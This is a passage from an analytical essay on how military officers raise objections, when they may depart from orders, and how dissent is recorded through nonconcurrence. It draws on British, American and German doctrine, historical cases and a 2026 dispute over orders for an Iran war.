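Brigade planners work without a National Security Council and may have hours rather than weeks. Their silence is also more likely to come from rank and annual reports than from civilians' deference to soldiers. Chilcot's report gives the Army good reason to worry about groupthink, but it isn't evidence that the guide prevents it. In *Virtuous Decision-Making in War*, Roberts doubted even the original handbook, which he thought addressed only superficially a peculiarly British weakness in joint decisions by politicians and the military.

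### What the guide asks of each side

In the version that the British Army reprints, a person who offers a challenge should:

- be courteous;
- explain the reasoning and bring evidence, without wandering from the point;
- question the issue rather than the person, and show respect for the approach in dispute;
- choose the time and the medium, since a private conversation or a small meeting may work better than a large one where people expect a decision;
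- speak early enough for a change of course to be possible;
- accept the decision if it stays the same.

The list for the person on the receiving end is longer. That person should:

- not take the challenge personally;
- let people know that challenge is welcome, and leave room for it in the working routine;
- look for people who really think differently, and not settle for variations on the usual view;
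- let staff explain a different view in full, give them credit for it, and not expect them to have a solution ready;
- visibly give the challenge serious thought, and check that people aren't just saying what the boss wants to hear;
- reply with respect, never belittle a view, and never sideline the person who offered it, even after the event;
- explain the reasons for rejecting a challenge, with evidence where necessary;
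- encourage the use of evidence from outside the organisation;
- support juniors and peers who want to challenge someone more senior.

The American texts don't require a commander to explain a refusal. A British commander who follows the guide's item about reasons has to say something like "the lead battalion will halt at noon, and I accept that". One such sentence is enough to tell the officer whether to stop objecting or explain the figures again. A commander who has no time for that can give the reason later, though by then it may not help.

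Unlike General Rainey, the guide also doesn't require the person who objects to offer an alternative. This suits staff work, where the person who spots a problem often isn't the one who can solve it. The engineer may know where to put a fuel point on the far bank, but won't think about it until someone says one is needed.

The ban on sidelining is the boldest promise in the guide and the hardest to check. It rightly applies after the event too, because a commander who resents an objection may not react in the meeting. The brigade commander might leave the logistics officer out of the next small planning group, and could always explain this by the size of the room or the need for someone with more experience of bridging. The guide doesn't make anyone responsible for noticing when a commander breaks the ban.

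It also doesn't offer an appeal against a bad plan. Its introduction mentions options for people who feel that nobody is listening, including the ministry's confidential hotline, but the list of options limits whistleblowing to cases where someone hasn't observed "regularity or propriety". In British government, these terms concern whether public bodies have proper authority for what they spend and whether officials behave as they should. A plan that would leave a battalion without fuel by noon breaches neither standard. Once the commander has considered the logistics officer's warning and rejected it, the officer has to accept the decision, as in the Marine Corps.

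### Criticism and later changes

The British Army knew before 2023 that some of its people were uneasy about challenge to superiors. The Army Inspectorate examined the subject in *Evolving the Challenge Culture within the Army* (2022), and the note quotes the Army Inspector's remark from it that a challenge culture can seem "an anathema to us in a highly hierarchical organisation", but also a key driver of better decisions. The remark does not show how common either attitude is or whether units with more challenge perform better. The note cites nothing else from the study, so its case for challenge rests mainly on civilian research into teams and on past failures.

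The note's sharpest critic, Phil Mitten, thinks it is too timid. In *Army Followership*, published by Wavell Room, where he is the editor for people and leadership, he argues that traditionalism and risk aversion are holding the Army back. He complains that the Army still thinks of followership mainly as something subordinates do for the people above them, though he doesn't object to the duty to challenge or to the spectrum. He wants doctrine to cover "360° followership", in which leaders also choose to let their subordinates lead them and colleagues follow one another. He says ego and fear stop leaders from doing this. He also finds the note muddled, because its first seven paragraphs variously call followership an act, a relationship, a role and a partnership.

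The muddle is real, but the broader charge seems overstated. The note states that a person in authority will sometimes have to follow someone more junior, and that nobody is purely a leader or a follower. Its appendix places more demands on the person challenged than on the challenger. Mitten has a better case on emphasis, because the behaviour the note describes in most detail, from self-discipline to tactful communication, is that of a good subordinate. He expects traditionalists to reply that leaders should be out in front setting the direction, and answers that this assumes a leader who already has all the solutions. Allen was more favourable, calling the note a move in the right direction, but wanted annual reports to reward good followers too.

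Taylor (2026), a corporal, makes a more practical complaint in *Elective Challenge for Junior Commander Development*. He points out that the note gives only one page of guidance on how to challenge. Most of his article uses "challenge" to mean taking on demanding voluntary work, such as renovating a run-down corporals' club, but he also describes the Challenge Triangle, an aid the Centre for Army Leadership had just released. It consists of consequences, standards and values, and should give leaders of every rank the confidence to enforce standards. The columnist who introduced it in *Ground view* in *Soldier*, the British Army's magazine, describes it as a decision-making model for speaking up confidently and proportionately.

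Enforcing standards is a somewhat different task from questioning a plan, and the British Army's 2026 booklet also leans towards the first. It requires every soldier and officer to have the moral courage to challenge any *behaviour* that threatens the Army's values, whatever the rank of the person responsible. The Army has strong reasons for this. After the killing of Baha Mousa, an Iraqi civilian, in 2003, a British Army report on abuse in Iraq described a "wall of silence" among soldiers protecting one another, and called it a lack of integrity rather than a form of loyalty.

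But a soldier who has learned to report a beating hasn't necessarily learned to tell a brigadier that the fuel won't last. Someone reporting a beating can point to a broken rule, but in a disagreement about fuel, a decent and competent commander may be wrong, and so may the objector. The 2023 note covers both kinds of challenge, and the risk is that officers come to think of challenge as something one does to wrongdoers, so that a commander would take a question about fuel as an accusation.

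### Australia and Germany

Chilcot's findings have also reached Australian officers through *Do you embrace challenge?*, an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The article, which isn't doctrine, cites the British government's groupthink and urges leaders to be comfortable when team members dissent. Its most useful observation is that groupthink can arise without a bully, in a close team with a strong leader, because people who like working together are reluctant to break a consensus. A brigade staff that gets on well may therefore need more encouragement to disagree than an unhappy one.

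West Germany built its new armed forces in 1955 on *Innere Führung*, roughly "inner leadership", a concept that treats the soldier as a citizen in uniform. The reformers had seen what unconditional obedience could do under Hitler, and wanted soldiers to keep their conscience and civil rights while serving. The British note quotes the German regulation on *Innere Führung*, but the quotation is about trust, not objecting.

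German law sets firm rules on objecting. Under the Soldiers' Act, soldiers must carry out orders completely, conscientiously and without delay. They are not guilty of disobedience if they decline an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and they must refuse one that would make them commit a crime. A separate law on military complaints lets soldiers complain if they believe a superior has treated them wrongly. They must wait a night and then have a month to submit the complaint. Whoever decides it must answer in writing, with reasons, and nobody may penalise a soldier for a complaint that proves unfounded. Soldiers can also write directly to the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces without asking a superior.

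This procedure gives German soldiers a right to some of what the British guide only recommends, above all a reasoned answer and protection from reprisal. But it is meant for grievances, and a complaint against an order doesn't suspend the duty to carry it out. A German logistics officer couldn't sensibly use the procedure to contest a river crossing, and would still depend on a commander willing to listen to an argument about the plan.

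| | Is objecting a duty? | Must the superior respond? | Is there a route of appeal? | When must objection stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Army) | Candor is a virtue, and FM 1 permits officers to raise concerns | No, though the Army praises leaders who are open to advice | A staff section can record a nonconcurrence, but the plan can still go ahead | At the decision, unless the order is unlawful; Rainey also accepts private disagreement afterwards |
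| United States (Marine Corps) | Yes, until the commander states a decision | Seniors must encourage candor but need not explain a refusal | A Marine Corps Association article advises persisting through the chain of command | When the commander states a decision |
| Britain | Yes, for every follower | The guide says that superiors should explain why they reject a challenge | Whistleblowing covers irregular or improper conduct, not a bad plan | Once the commander has considered the challenge and decided, unless new facts emerge or the order is immoral or unlawful |
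| Germany | Soldiers must refuse a criminal order, a narrower duty than contesting a bad plan | Yes, in writing and with reasons, if the soldier makes a formal complaint | Formal complaint about wrong treatment, or a letter to the parliamentary commissioner | A complaint may continue, but the soldier must meanwhile carry out a binding order |

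## May an officer depart from an order once the decision is made?

Once the colonel has heard the objections, chosen the upstream route for the river crossing and issued the order, the officers who opposed that route must support it. Doctrine still lets them depart from the order if the situation has changed, if carrying out one of its tasks would defeat the purpose of the operation, or if the order is unlawful. It doesn't let them depart from the order just because they think the colonel chose badly, and soldiers and scholars disagree about whether it should.

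### When the situation changes

In ordinary cases, disciplined initiative calls for an officer to depart from the wording of an order when that is necessary to achieve its purpose. Suppose the lead battalion finds its upstream landing site under water. The order names that site, but the colonel's intent is to hold the bridge by dawn. A battalion commander who waits on the bank for new instructions fails in the duty despite following the order's wording. The U.S. Army expects soldiers to "fulfill the purpose, not merely the letter, of received orders", and the British Army describes an absolute "responsibility to act" to achieve the superior commander's intent.

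The same intent limits what the battalion commander can do. The British Army wants followers to act within their own competence and authority, and to ask their superiors where the limits of acceptable risk are if they aren't sure. Landing a few hundred metres away is probably within those limits, but landing in the next battalion's sector may not be, because that battalion's mortars could be about to fire there.

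### Milley's two hills

General Mark Milley, then the U.S. Army's chief of staff, made the point more provocatively in a talk in Washington in May 2017. *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports that he wanted subordinates to know they could disobey "a specified task, in order to accomplish the purpose". Milley imagined ordering a young officer to seize Hill 101 to destroy the enemy. If the officer arrives and sees that the enemy is on Hill 102, Milley said, the officer should take Hill 102 and shouldn't have to call back for permission.

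Milley called this "disciplined disobedience". An article on War on the Rocks, a national security site, compares it to the "selective disobedience" that an earlier Army chief endorsed in the late 1970s. Milley revived the idea because he expected wars in which units would be surrounded, constantly moving and often unable to reach their headquarters.

It is doubtful that the officer on Hill 102 disobeyed. The order contained a task and a purpose, and when the task no longer served the purpose, the officer followed the purpose. Milley said that the Army's mission command doctrine already described what he wanted. On this reading, "disobedience" is another name for disciplined initiative.

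Going ahead without a call is the more contentious part. An officer whose radio is dead has no choice, but if it works, a call takes a minute and may reveal something the officer can't see from the foot of the hill. Another unit may need somebody on Hill 101 to protect its flank, or the division's artillery may be about to shell Hill 102. Milley's example leaves out neighbouring units, so the officer's decision can't hurt them. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, points out that shared doctrine and a common order coordinate everyone's actions, so a subordinate's disobedience "can disastrously bewilder his commander".

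Intelligent disobedience raises a similar difficulty. The British Army says it requires the highest degree of trust, because the leader must rely on the follower to serve the overall intent even when this means contravening a lawful order. The follower's reasons and judgment distinguish it from wilful disobedience, but other people assess them once they know the outcome. Milley promised a pat on the back to the officer who disobeys for the right purpose, but an officer with equally good reasons who takes Hill 102 and loses half a company may be judged more harshly.

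Milley also doubted that the Army was ready for this. He complained that in practice it micromanaged subordinates and specified too much in regulations and messages, and he thought soldiers would have to practise independence every day. A lieutenant who has never been free to change a training schedule is unlikely to depart from orders during an attack.

### Sergeant Rubarth at the Meuse

The Centre for Army Leadership has used a German case to prompt British soldiers to discuss disobedience. *The Intelligently Disobedient Soldier* (Clark, 2017) describes what Walther Rubarth, a sergeant in the 10th Panzer Division, did south of Sedan at 6 p.m. on 13 May 1940. His 11-man team had crossed the Meuse under machine-gun fire and fought through several French defensive lines to its objective, where he had orders to hold and wait for reinforcements.

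An infantry officer joined Rubarth at the edge of a trench and told him to set up a defensive position. Rubarth objected. The neighbouring 1st Panzer Division had stalled on the river bank, and his team was well placed to get behind the French soldiers who were pinning the division down. The officer argued that the other division wasn't their concern, but Rubarth persuaded him to agree to the attack. Rubarth briefed his men within a minute and set off. Clark credits the attack with opening up the heart of the French defences. The German army gave Rubarth a commission and the Knight's Cross.

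Clark presents this as intelligent disobedience, but Rubarth moved only after the officer had agreed, which makes it closer to a very quick constructive challenge. Perhaps the officer had no authority to change the original order, in which case both men disobeyed it, but Rubarth had still persuaded the superior who was there. The case would be harder if the officer had refused. The opportunity would have been just as good, but Rubarth would have been defying someone who had heard the new information and rejected it. The British Army's grounds for intelligent disobedience would hardly cover him, since they concern information that the leader doesn't have.

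Clark ends by inviting discussion of the disadvantages of intelligent disobedience, how well British Army culture embraces it, whether it is compatible with leadership doctrine and which leadership behaviours it requires. Clark also asks how to tell it from purposeless disobedience, whether it is harder for soldiers than for officers, and how culture, education and training would have to change. British doctrine has since adopted the idea, which settles the question of compatibility, but the other questions remain open.

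Rubarth's success makes the disadvantages of departing from an order hard to see. If French troops had retaken the position while he was away, the reinforcements would have walked into them. Clark concedes that people rarely recorded cases from the 1940 campaign in which initiative failed, so nobody can say how often a sergeant's initiative got his team killed. The story of Marshall's outburst to Pershing has the same weakness when used as evidence about candor.

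To tell intelligent disobedience from the purposeless kind, a subordinate could ask whether the commander would repeat the order after seeing what the subordinate can see. A commander standing in Rubarth's trench might well have sent him on. But the colonel would order the upstream crossing again, because he has already seen the fuel figures. The test is weak because the subordinate has to guess what the commander would think, and an eager subordinate will tend to guess in favour of attacking.

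Clark suspects that defying an order was harder for soldiers than for officers. This is plausible, since Rubarth was a sergeant contradicting an officer who had just barked at him. Clark also thinks the idea was probably fully accepted only in elite German formations, and asks whether one army can adopt it from another.

The German example has a moral limit too. The army that rewarded Rubarth for improving on his orders also took part in the crimes of the Nazi state, so soldiers can evidently learn to depart from tactical orders without learning to refuse criminal ones.

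### Unlawful orders

The U.S. Army requires soldiers to refuse unlawful orders, but expects them to seek clarification first. A soldier who suspects that an order is unlawful should fully understand its details and original intent, and ask the person who issued it for immediate clarification. If the question is more complex, the soldier should seek legal counsel. If clarification doesn't resolve the objection, the soldier must refuse. FM 1 supports these early steps by stating that obedience doesn't preclude raising concerns.

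Suppose the colonel radios the battalion at the captured bridge to "get rid of the prisoners" before moving on. The battalion commander should ask what that means. The commander can obey if it means handing them to the military police, but has to refuse if it means shooting them, and doesn't need a lawyer's opinion first. The colonel also bears some of the burden, because the Army tells leaders not to use vague orders to avoid responsibility.

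When there is no time to consult anyone, the Army asks soldiers to make the best judgment they can, based on its values and their own experience, study and earlier reflection. Its example of moral courage is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who saw American soldiers killing civilians at My Lai, in Vietnam, on 16 March 1968. Thompson landed and questioned a young officer, who told him it was none of his business. He took off, saw more shooting, and landed again, this time between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his gunner to fire on the soldiers if necessary, then flew the villagers to safety. His radio reports led to a cease-fire.

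Thompson asked for an explanation before he acted, much as the Army now advises. In the manual's account, though, no one orders him to kill civilians. He stopped crimes that others were committing, which took more courage than refusing to take part and is a somewhat different duty.

Most doubtful orders are less obviously unlawful than those at My Lai. The Orders Project (2025), which puts American service members in touch with experienced lawyers, says they may face discipline for disobeying an order that turns out to be lawful or for obeying one that turns out to be unlawful. But according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, superior orders are usually a defence unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or any sensible person would have known. When the law is unclear, obeying is therefore safer for the soldier, though it may not be safer for the people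 affected by the order.

In November 2025, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democratic lawmakers released a video reminding troops of this duty to refuse illegal orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly in January 2026 and moved to cut his retired rank and pay, but a federal judge blocked the punishment on 12 February. At an appeal hearing in May, one judge said that the Naval Academy teaches the same duty, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). The government's lawyer accepted that an academy instructor could teach it, but said that Kelly's statements as a whole showed an intent to "counsel disobedience", according to Mountain Media News' *Whether Sen. Mark Kelly advised 'disobedience' to service members argued*. The injunction still stood in mid-September while the case continued, according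 to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Blocked From Punishing Mark Kelly Over Military Speech* (2026). The dispute is about a retired officer's freedom of speech, and neither side denies that troops may refuse an illegal order.

### A lawful plan that looks wrong

None of this helps the logistics officer who still thinks on Thursday that the upstream crossing is a mistake. Disciplined initiative doesn't apply, because the trucks are intact and the river hasn't changed. The order is also lawful. Lawfare considers a much graver case, asking what would have followed if Milley, by then the president's chief military adviser, had failed to talk the president out of a rash military action after the 2020 election. It concludes that he would not necessarily have had to disobey the order as unlawful.

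Milley's argument does not justify sending the fuel by the road, even if the logistics officer believes that the crossing will fail and that the road would better serve the purpose of taking the bridge. The officer on Hill 102 knew where the enemy was and the commander didn't, whereas the logistics officer knows nothing that the colonel hasn't heard and only weighs it differently. The Modern War Institute likewise distinguishes missing orders, failed communications and a subordinate's better view of the situation from cases in which the subordinate "simply decides that he has a better idea".

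British doctrine accepts immorality as a ground for resisting an order, so a British officer who expects the crossing to waste lives might call the order immoral. An American argument about generals and their civilian leaders is mainly about whether a plan can be bad enough to be immoral.

### Milburn's case for dissent

Andrew Milburn, then a Marine lieutenant colonel, argued in *Breaking Ranks* (2010) that an officer is sometimes obliged to disobey a legal order. He wrote mainly about the relation between senior officers and civilian leaders, which differs from that between a commander and a staff, but he said the same principles apply when the order comes from a superior officer.

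Milburn begins with the idea that officers belong to a profession with its own ethics, and he stresses that their oath contains no promise of obedience. No service lists obedience among its core values, and federal law makes commanding officers responsible for the welfare of their troops. He concludes that officers have moral autonomy and must disobey an order they consider immoral.

He adds that policy and military strategy overlap too much for officers to confine themselves to purely military objections. If Congress neglects its duties and the courts act years too late, a senior officer may be the only person able to prevent a disaster.

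Much of Milburn's argument depends on his definition of "immoral", which covers any order likely to harm the nation, the military or subordinates in a way that its likely benefits don't *clearly* outweigh. By this definition, many bad plans are immoral orders. An attack whose benefits will probably, but not clearly, outweigh the harm would count as immoral, and many attacks look like that when the commander orders them.

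Milburn's examples are also weaker than they appear. One is the May 2003 decision to disband Iraq's security institutions and purge members of Saddam Hussein's party from public life. Milburn asks readers to assume that the policy was bad and that a reasonable person could have predicted its results, but an officer at the time would have had to establish both. His other main example is the detention of prisoners at Guantánamo, where the Supreme Court later found that the government had violated the Geneva Conventions. That example supports the duty to refuse unlawful orders, which nobody in this debate disputes.

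Milburn also surveyed 20 officers at the Marine Corps War College, and all of them said they would disobey a lawful order in some circumstances. But he asked *under what circumstances* an officer would be justified in "dissenting or disobeying", which assumes that such circumstances exist and doesn't separate disobedience from dissent. One officer gave the example of an order that would get someone killed "needlessly". Most officers would agree, but the colonel doesn't think the losses at the river will be needless.

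### The case for obedience

Richard Myers, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the start of the Iraq war, and the historian Richard Kohn had set out the opposing view in *Foreign Affairs* in 2007, in response to complaints that the generals had been too docile over Iraq. As Milburn quotes them, they argued that people can differ over what is moral or professional, and that the United States has no tradition of military resignation, "and for good reason".

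The reason is civilian control. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief and gives Congress the power to raise armies and decide on war. On this view, elected leaders have a right to be wrong, and voters can punish them for it. Yingling (2010) replied to Milburn in *Breaking Ranks?* that no other liberty is safe for long unless the armed forces remain strictly subordinate to civil authority. Yingling had accused Congress earlier that year of all but abdicating its war powers, so he agreed with Milburn about the failure but disagreed that officers should make up for it.

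An officer who resigns over an order leaves someone else to carry it out. Kohn and others still object, because a general who resigns in protest uses the prestige of the uniform to pressure elected leaders. A president who has been through this has a reason to choose the next general for political loyalty and to tell that general less. If presidents respond this way, resigning in protest would reduce candor before later decisions.

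Milburn replies that generals like their jobs and would rarely give up their careers. Civilians could still dismiss them, and in his view American officers haven't overstepped in this way since 1783, when a group of them planned to press Congress for back pay. But he also thinks that a silent resignation achieves little and wants the officer to announce it publicly, which is what worries his opponents most.

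His best reply is that if officers can't act on their own view of right and wrong because views differ, they are only functionaries carrying out instructions. He has a point, because officers already have to judge whether an order is lawful, and they can disagree about that too. But lawyers and courts can help settle whether an order is lawful, while a forecast that a policy will do more harm than good can be checked only against what happens later. Officers can also exercise moral judgment by giving blunt advice, without having a right to disobey if it is rejected.

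The critics' position is hardest to defend when a decision is lawful, disastrous and impossible to reverse. It is easier to grant civilians a right to be wrong about a weapons programme than about a war. The critics have to answer that an army that chooses which lawful orders to obey is the greater danger over time, but that doesn't help the people who die in the meantime. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer’s Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, sees a real contradiction in the professional code, which requires obedience to preserve civilian control and disobedience to prevent civilians from misusing the military.

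Only part of this applies to a brigade headquarters. The colonel is not elected, so the constitutional argument applies only indirectly. The need for coordination is stronger, because several battalions will be relying on the same order within hours. Milburn writes in a later essay for War on the Rocks that the obligation grows with an officer's rank. Even by Milburn's account, the logistics officer has a weak claim, and he could not resign before dawn.

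But the logistics officer could quietly do the job badly. About a third of the officers in Milburn's survey favoured indirect methods, such as leaking to journalists or deliberately delaying, which soldiers call "slow-rolling". One Army colonel said slow-rolling was the most common form of disobedience he had seen. Milburn rejects it because it is deceptive and because an officer who is sure of being right may be wrong. He wants officers either to accept responsibility for an order or to disobey it openly. At the river, a logistics officer who sent the fuel column late would make the lead battalion run out of fuel as predicted, and the colonel would never find out whether the plan had been at fault.

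## How can a staff officer put an objection on record?

A logistics officer who has lost the argument about the upstream crossing can object openly instead of deliberately sending the fuel late. In American headquarters, a staff section can record a nonconcurrence, a formal disagreement with a proposal, but must still help carry out whatever the commander approves.

### From the draft to the commander's signature

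Staff officers record nonconcurrence mainly in formal staff papers. An appendix to *FM 6-0* (2022), the U.S. Army's manual on staff organization, provides formats for two of these papers. The staff study is used to work through a problem and recommend a solution, and the decision paper is used to request a commander's approval.

Suppose that, a month after the crossing, the brigade's operations officer proposes moving the battalions' fuel trucks into a single brigade pool. He works out whom the pool would affect and sends them the draft. The logistics section would have to run the pool and the battalions would lose trucks, so he needs an answer from all of them. Each marks the paper "concur" or "nonconcur". The answer commits the whole section, so its head, or someone with the head's authority, has to approve it.

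The Army has long required a section that nonconcurs to explain why, usually on a separate sheet attached to the paper. "Logistics has concerns about the pool" would be useless. The logistics officer might write that on the last exercise two battalions twenty kilometres apart needed fuel in the same hour, and that pooled trucks could have reached only one of them. She might add that her section would concur if each battalion kept two trucks, which gives the author a change he can accept.

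If he accepts the objection, he changes the draft and the nonconcurrence disappears. Much of the procedure's value probably comes from changes like this, which leave no trace in the final paper. If he doesn't accept the objection, he writes a signed reply, which the Army calls a consideration of nonconcurrence, explaining why he still recommends the pool.

The colonel then receives the recommendation, the objection in the logistics section's own words, and the author's reply. The sections don't vote, so the colonel can approve the pool even if all of them nonconcur. The colonel doesn't have to give reasons, but the logistics officer can at least see from the reply whether the author understood her figures.

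The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, follows a similar method on a larger scale. It has to consult the services and the major commands as well as its own directorates, so it circulates drafts electronically and sets a deadline. When it revises joint doctrine, reviewers grade their comments by seriousness. A critical comment means the reviewer will nonconcur unless the author resolves the problem, while an administrative one may concern punctuation. Disputes that the author and reviewer can't settle go up to more senior officers on both sides. A major who spots a problem may therefore have to convince her own general before anyone else hears a formal objection.

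### Objecting when there is no time for a staff paper

A staff study doesn't suit a brigade that has to seize a bridge within days. The U.S. Army's planning sequence has no step at which each section signs for or against a course of action. The earlier 2015 edition of *FM 6-0* places the chapter on staff studies directly after a general problem-solving method, which suits a question about the truck pool much better than an operation to seize a bridge.

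The logistics officer can still put her objection in writing. Her running estimate can state that her section can fully support the road option but can support the upstream crossing only until noon. The same sentence can go in the table comparing the options and on a slide in the decision briefing. If the colonel chooses the crossing anyway, the executive officer can note in the headquarters log that logistics advised against it and that the colonel accepted the risk. A log entry wouldn't break even the Marine Corps' rule about supporting a decision, because it doesn't reopen the argument.

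These notes are weaker than a nonconcurrence because nobody has to answer them. They also leave out the officers who kept quiet. If the intelligence officer had a doubt about the far bank and didn't mention it, the log will look the same as if he had none. A colonel could fix this in a few minutes by asking each section, before choosing, whether it can support the option and what worries it most, and having someone write down the answers.

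### The German chief of staff

The German army once gave the chief of staff in each major headquarters a much stronger position. From the wars against Napoleon onwards, when August von Gneisenau served as chief of staff to Gebhard von Blücher, the Prussian army paired commanders with chiefs of staff from the General Staff, a small corps of specially trained officers. The commander decided, but the chief of staff shared responsibility for the decision. If he disagreed, he could put his objection in writing and take it to the next higher headquarters.

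This right protected the army against incompetent commanders, some of whom owed their posts to birth. In 1914 the Kaiser's eldest son, aged 32, took command of an army with an experienced general, Konstantin Schmidt von Knobelsdorf, as his chief of staff. The Kaiser reportedly told his son to do whatever Knobelsdorf advised. The right also protected the chief of staff, who could dissociate himself from a plan he expected to fail. A commander who knew that a written objection might reach his own superior had a strong reason to resolve the disagreement before then, so the number of recorded dissents would understate the right's effect.

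The chief of staff shared the blame as well as the responsibility, and sometimes took all of it. In July 1916, in the first days of the Battle of the Somme, the German Second Army gave up ground south of the river. Erich von Falkenhayn, who then headed the General Staff, dismissed the army's chief of staff, Paul Grünert, but kept its commander, Fritz von Below. Grünert's replacement, Fritz von Lossberg, became known for taking over as chief of staff in armies in trouble. Before he went to the Sixth Army at Arras in April 1917, he obtained authority to issue orders in its commander's name. By then the chief of staff was close to being a second commander, and it was harder to tell whose decision an order was.

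Shortly before the Second World War, the German army gave up the chief of staff's joint responsibility, and with it his formal right to record dissent. The older arrangement was difficult to reconcile with Hitler's leadership principle, under which one man at each level decided, answered for the decision and expected obedience from everyone below. Chiefs of staff still advised and argued during the war, and many were very influential.

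In 1938 Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's General Staff, wrote a series of memoranda against attacking Czechoslovakia because he expected a general war that Germany would lose. He tried to persuade the senior generals to resign together, failed, and resigned alone that August. His case also shows the limit of the older right, which had let a chief of staff contest how an army or a corps fought but had never given the General Staff a say in whether Germany went to war.

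An American section that nonconcurs has a weaker power than the German chief of staff had. Its objection goes to the commander who is about to decide, not to that commander's superior, and the commander alone remains accountable for the result. But any section that a proposal affects can nonconcur, whereas only the chief of staff held the German right. Under the German system, the logistics officer at the river would have had to persuade the chief of staff to object for her.

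### Four admirals and generals object over Iran

In August 2026, some of the most senior American officers nonconcurred with an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Washington Post reported the case on 30 August, and The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the article as *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026). The account relies on unnamed people who described the classified Secretary of Defense Orders Book, which the Pentagon typically produces twice a month to show which ships, aircraft and troops are available worldwide and to direct where they go.

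The 14 August edition of the orders book, issued about six months into the war with Iran, directed some forces in the Middle East to stay through September and others to stay into 2027. Four officers responded with a "non-concur", which means that the officer disagrees but will carry out the order. *Pentagon cuts access to classified information amid Iran war concerns* (Lamothe and Horton, 2026) names them as General Alexus Grynkewich, head of European Command; General Francis Donovan, head of Southern Command; Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of Pacific Command; and Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's top officer.

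Their reasons differed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Grynkewich and Donovan warned that lending ships and surveillance aircraft to the war had weakened their ability to help defend the United States itself. Paparo objected to how much he had to keep supplying, including a carrier strike group. Caudle wrote that the Navy couldn't sustain its support for a conflict with no expected end date, and that barely a quarter of its destroyers were ready to deploy.

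The heads of the Army and the Air Force concurred, but each stressed that the extension carried significant risk. The count was four officers against and two in favour, although all six had warned Hegseth about the order. The written reasons are more informative than the labels, because a commander who asks only who concurred may miss a serious warning from someone who did.

Before publication, Hegseth's spokesman, Sean Parnell, declined to discuss the orders book. Afterwards he called publishing classified assessments from it a crime and said much of the Post's report was inaccurate, without specifying which parts. He also defended non-concurs, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Pushes Back on Report of Military Concerns About Iran*: "Non-concurs are standard. The Secretary sees them constantly." The Post stood by its report and denied that publishing it was a crime.

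Parnell may well be right that non-concurs are routine. Even Charlotte Clymer, a fierce critic of Hegseth, agrees in *Our Generals Have No Confidence in Hegseth* (2026), though she says that disagreement across so many commands is unprecedented. Neither gives figures, and outsiders can't count the entries in a classified book. One of the Post's sources said that commanders commonly discuss risk but that some had been franker than usual this time.

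The case is limited evidence about how a staff should advise a commander, because these officers were advising a civilian secretary, who answers to an elected president, and they lead large organizations of their own. They are less like a logistics officer than like battalion commanders protesting the loss of their trucks to another battalion. Such commanders know better than anyone how the loss will hurt their own units, but they have less reason to weigh what the other battalion gains. The four objections are therefore strong evidence that the extension had serious drawbacks, but weaker evidence that it was a mistake.

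The objections don't seem to have reversed the policy, though they may have changed details that remain classified. By mid-November a third aircraft carrier had arrived in the Middle East, and senators were worried that the Asia-Pacific had none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's pick for Navy secretary is likely to face Iran war questions* (2026). Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, acknowledged to them that the war was straining the Navy, but argued that it had set China back.

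Caudle was still the Navy's top officer that month, as Toropin's Associated Press report *Navy has quietly fired some commanders and other officials, drawing congressional pushback* shows. In late October the Pentagon did dismiss Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's head of strategy and plans, over alleged leaks. But the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon fires top general for alleged leaks to the media* lists reporters at the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal as the alleged recipients, and doesn't connect Sylvia with the orders book.

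The more direct consequence was that, within days of the Post's report, the Pentagon had removed decades of orders book files from an internal portal on a network for secret information, where defense officials and troops used to read them. Parnell didn't dispute this. A former defense official told Lamothe and Horton that commanders and their staffs rely on the book for urgent decisions, such as rerouting supplies when aircraft move from one command to another, and that the restriction would slow them down.

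### What a written record changes

An engineer who says nothing about the boats in a meeting may agree with the plan, may not have checked them, or may be afraid of the colonel. If he has to write "concur" next to his name, he has a reason to check the boats first, because he may later have to defend his answer. Written concurrence only works if the headquarters insists on an answer. NATO often uses a "silence procedure" instead, in which a draft passes unless a member objects by a deadline. This is quick, but it doesn't distinguish governments that support the draft from those that haven't read it.

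A record also preserves what people thought before they knew the outcome. If the lead battalion runs out of fuel at noon, the file shows whether the logistics officer warned the colonel, and neither of them can claim otherwise. If the battalion reaches the bridge with fuel to spare, she can go back to her figures and find out why she was wrong. A logistics officer who arrives in the summer could learn from either result, but only if the headquarters lets her see the file. The Pentagon's removal of the orders book shows how easily a headquarters can keep a record and still lose much of its use.

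The main drawback of putting an objection on record is that it identifies the objector. The name stays in the file after the argument has ended, and later superiors may see the objection as a sign of good judgment or of being difficult, with different consequences for the officer's career. An officer may therefore be unwilling to sign an objection that they would raise with the colonel in private.

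Leaks make the problem worse for both officers and commanders. Officers who expect a newspaper to print their objections may soften them, or write for the public instead of the commander. A commander with the same expectation may prefer to settle things aloud among a few people and leave nothing on paper. Parnell's two statements were consistent in principle, since a secretary can want objections to be both candid and secret. But when a department removes its files after a leak, officers elsewhere may conclude that the risk lies in writing an objection down.

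Staff sections can also use written objections to protect themselves from blame. A section that nonconcurs with everything can always point to a warning when something goes wrong, but the colonel will soon stop reading its objections. Authors can protect themselves too, by weakening a proposal until nobody objects, which leaves the colonel with a unanimously supported paper with very little in it. Software that drafts objections quickly could make both habits worse.

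No rule can fully prevent officers from objecting only to protect themselves, because a cautious written objection and a defensive one may use the same words. But a headquarters can ask every section that nonconcurs to state what change would make it concur, or to say that no change would. An officer who only wants protection will often find this hard to do. The logistics officer can do it in one line, by asking for two trucks per battalion in the pool or a fuel column ahead of the crossing.

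## Does the promotion system reward or punish candor?

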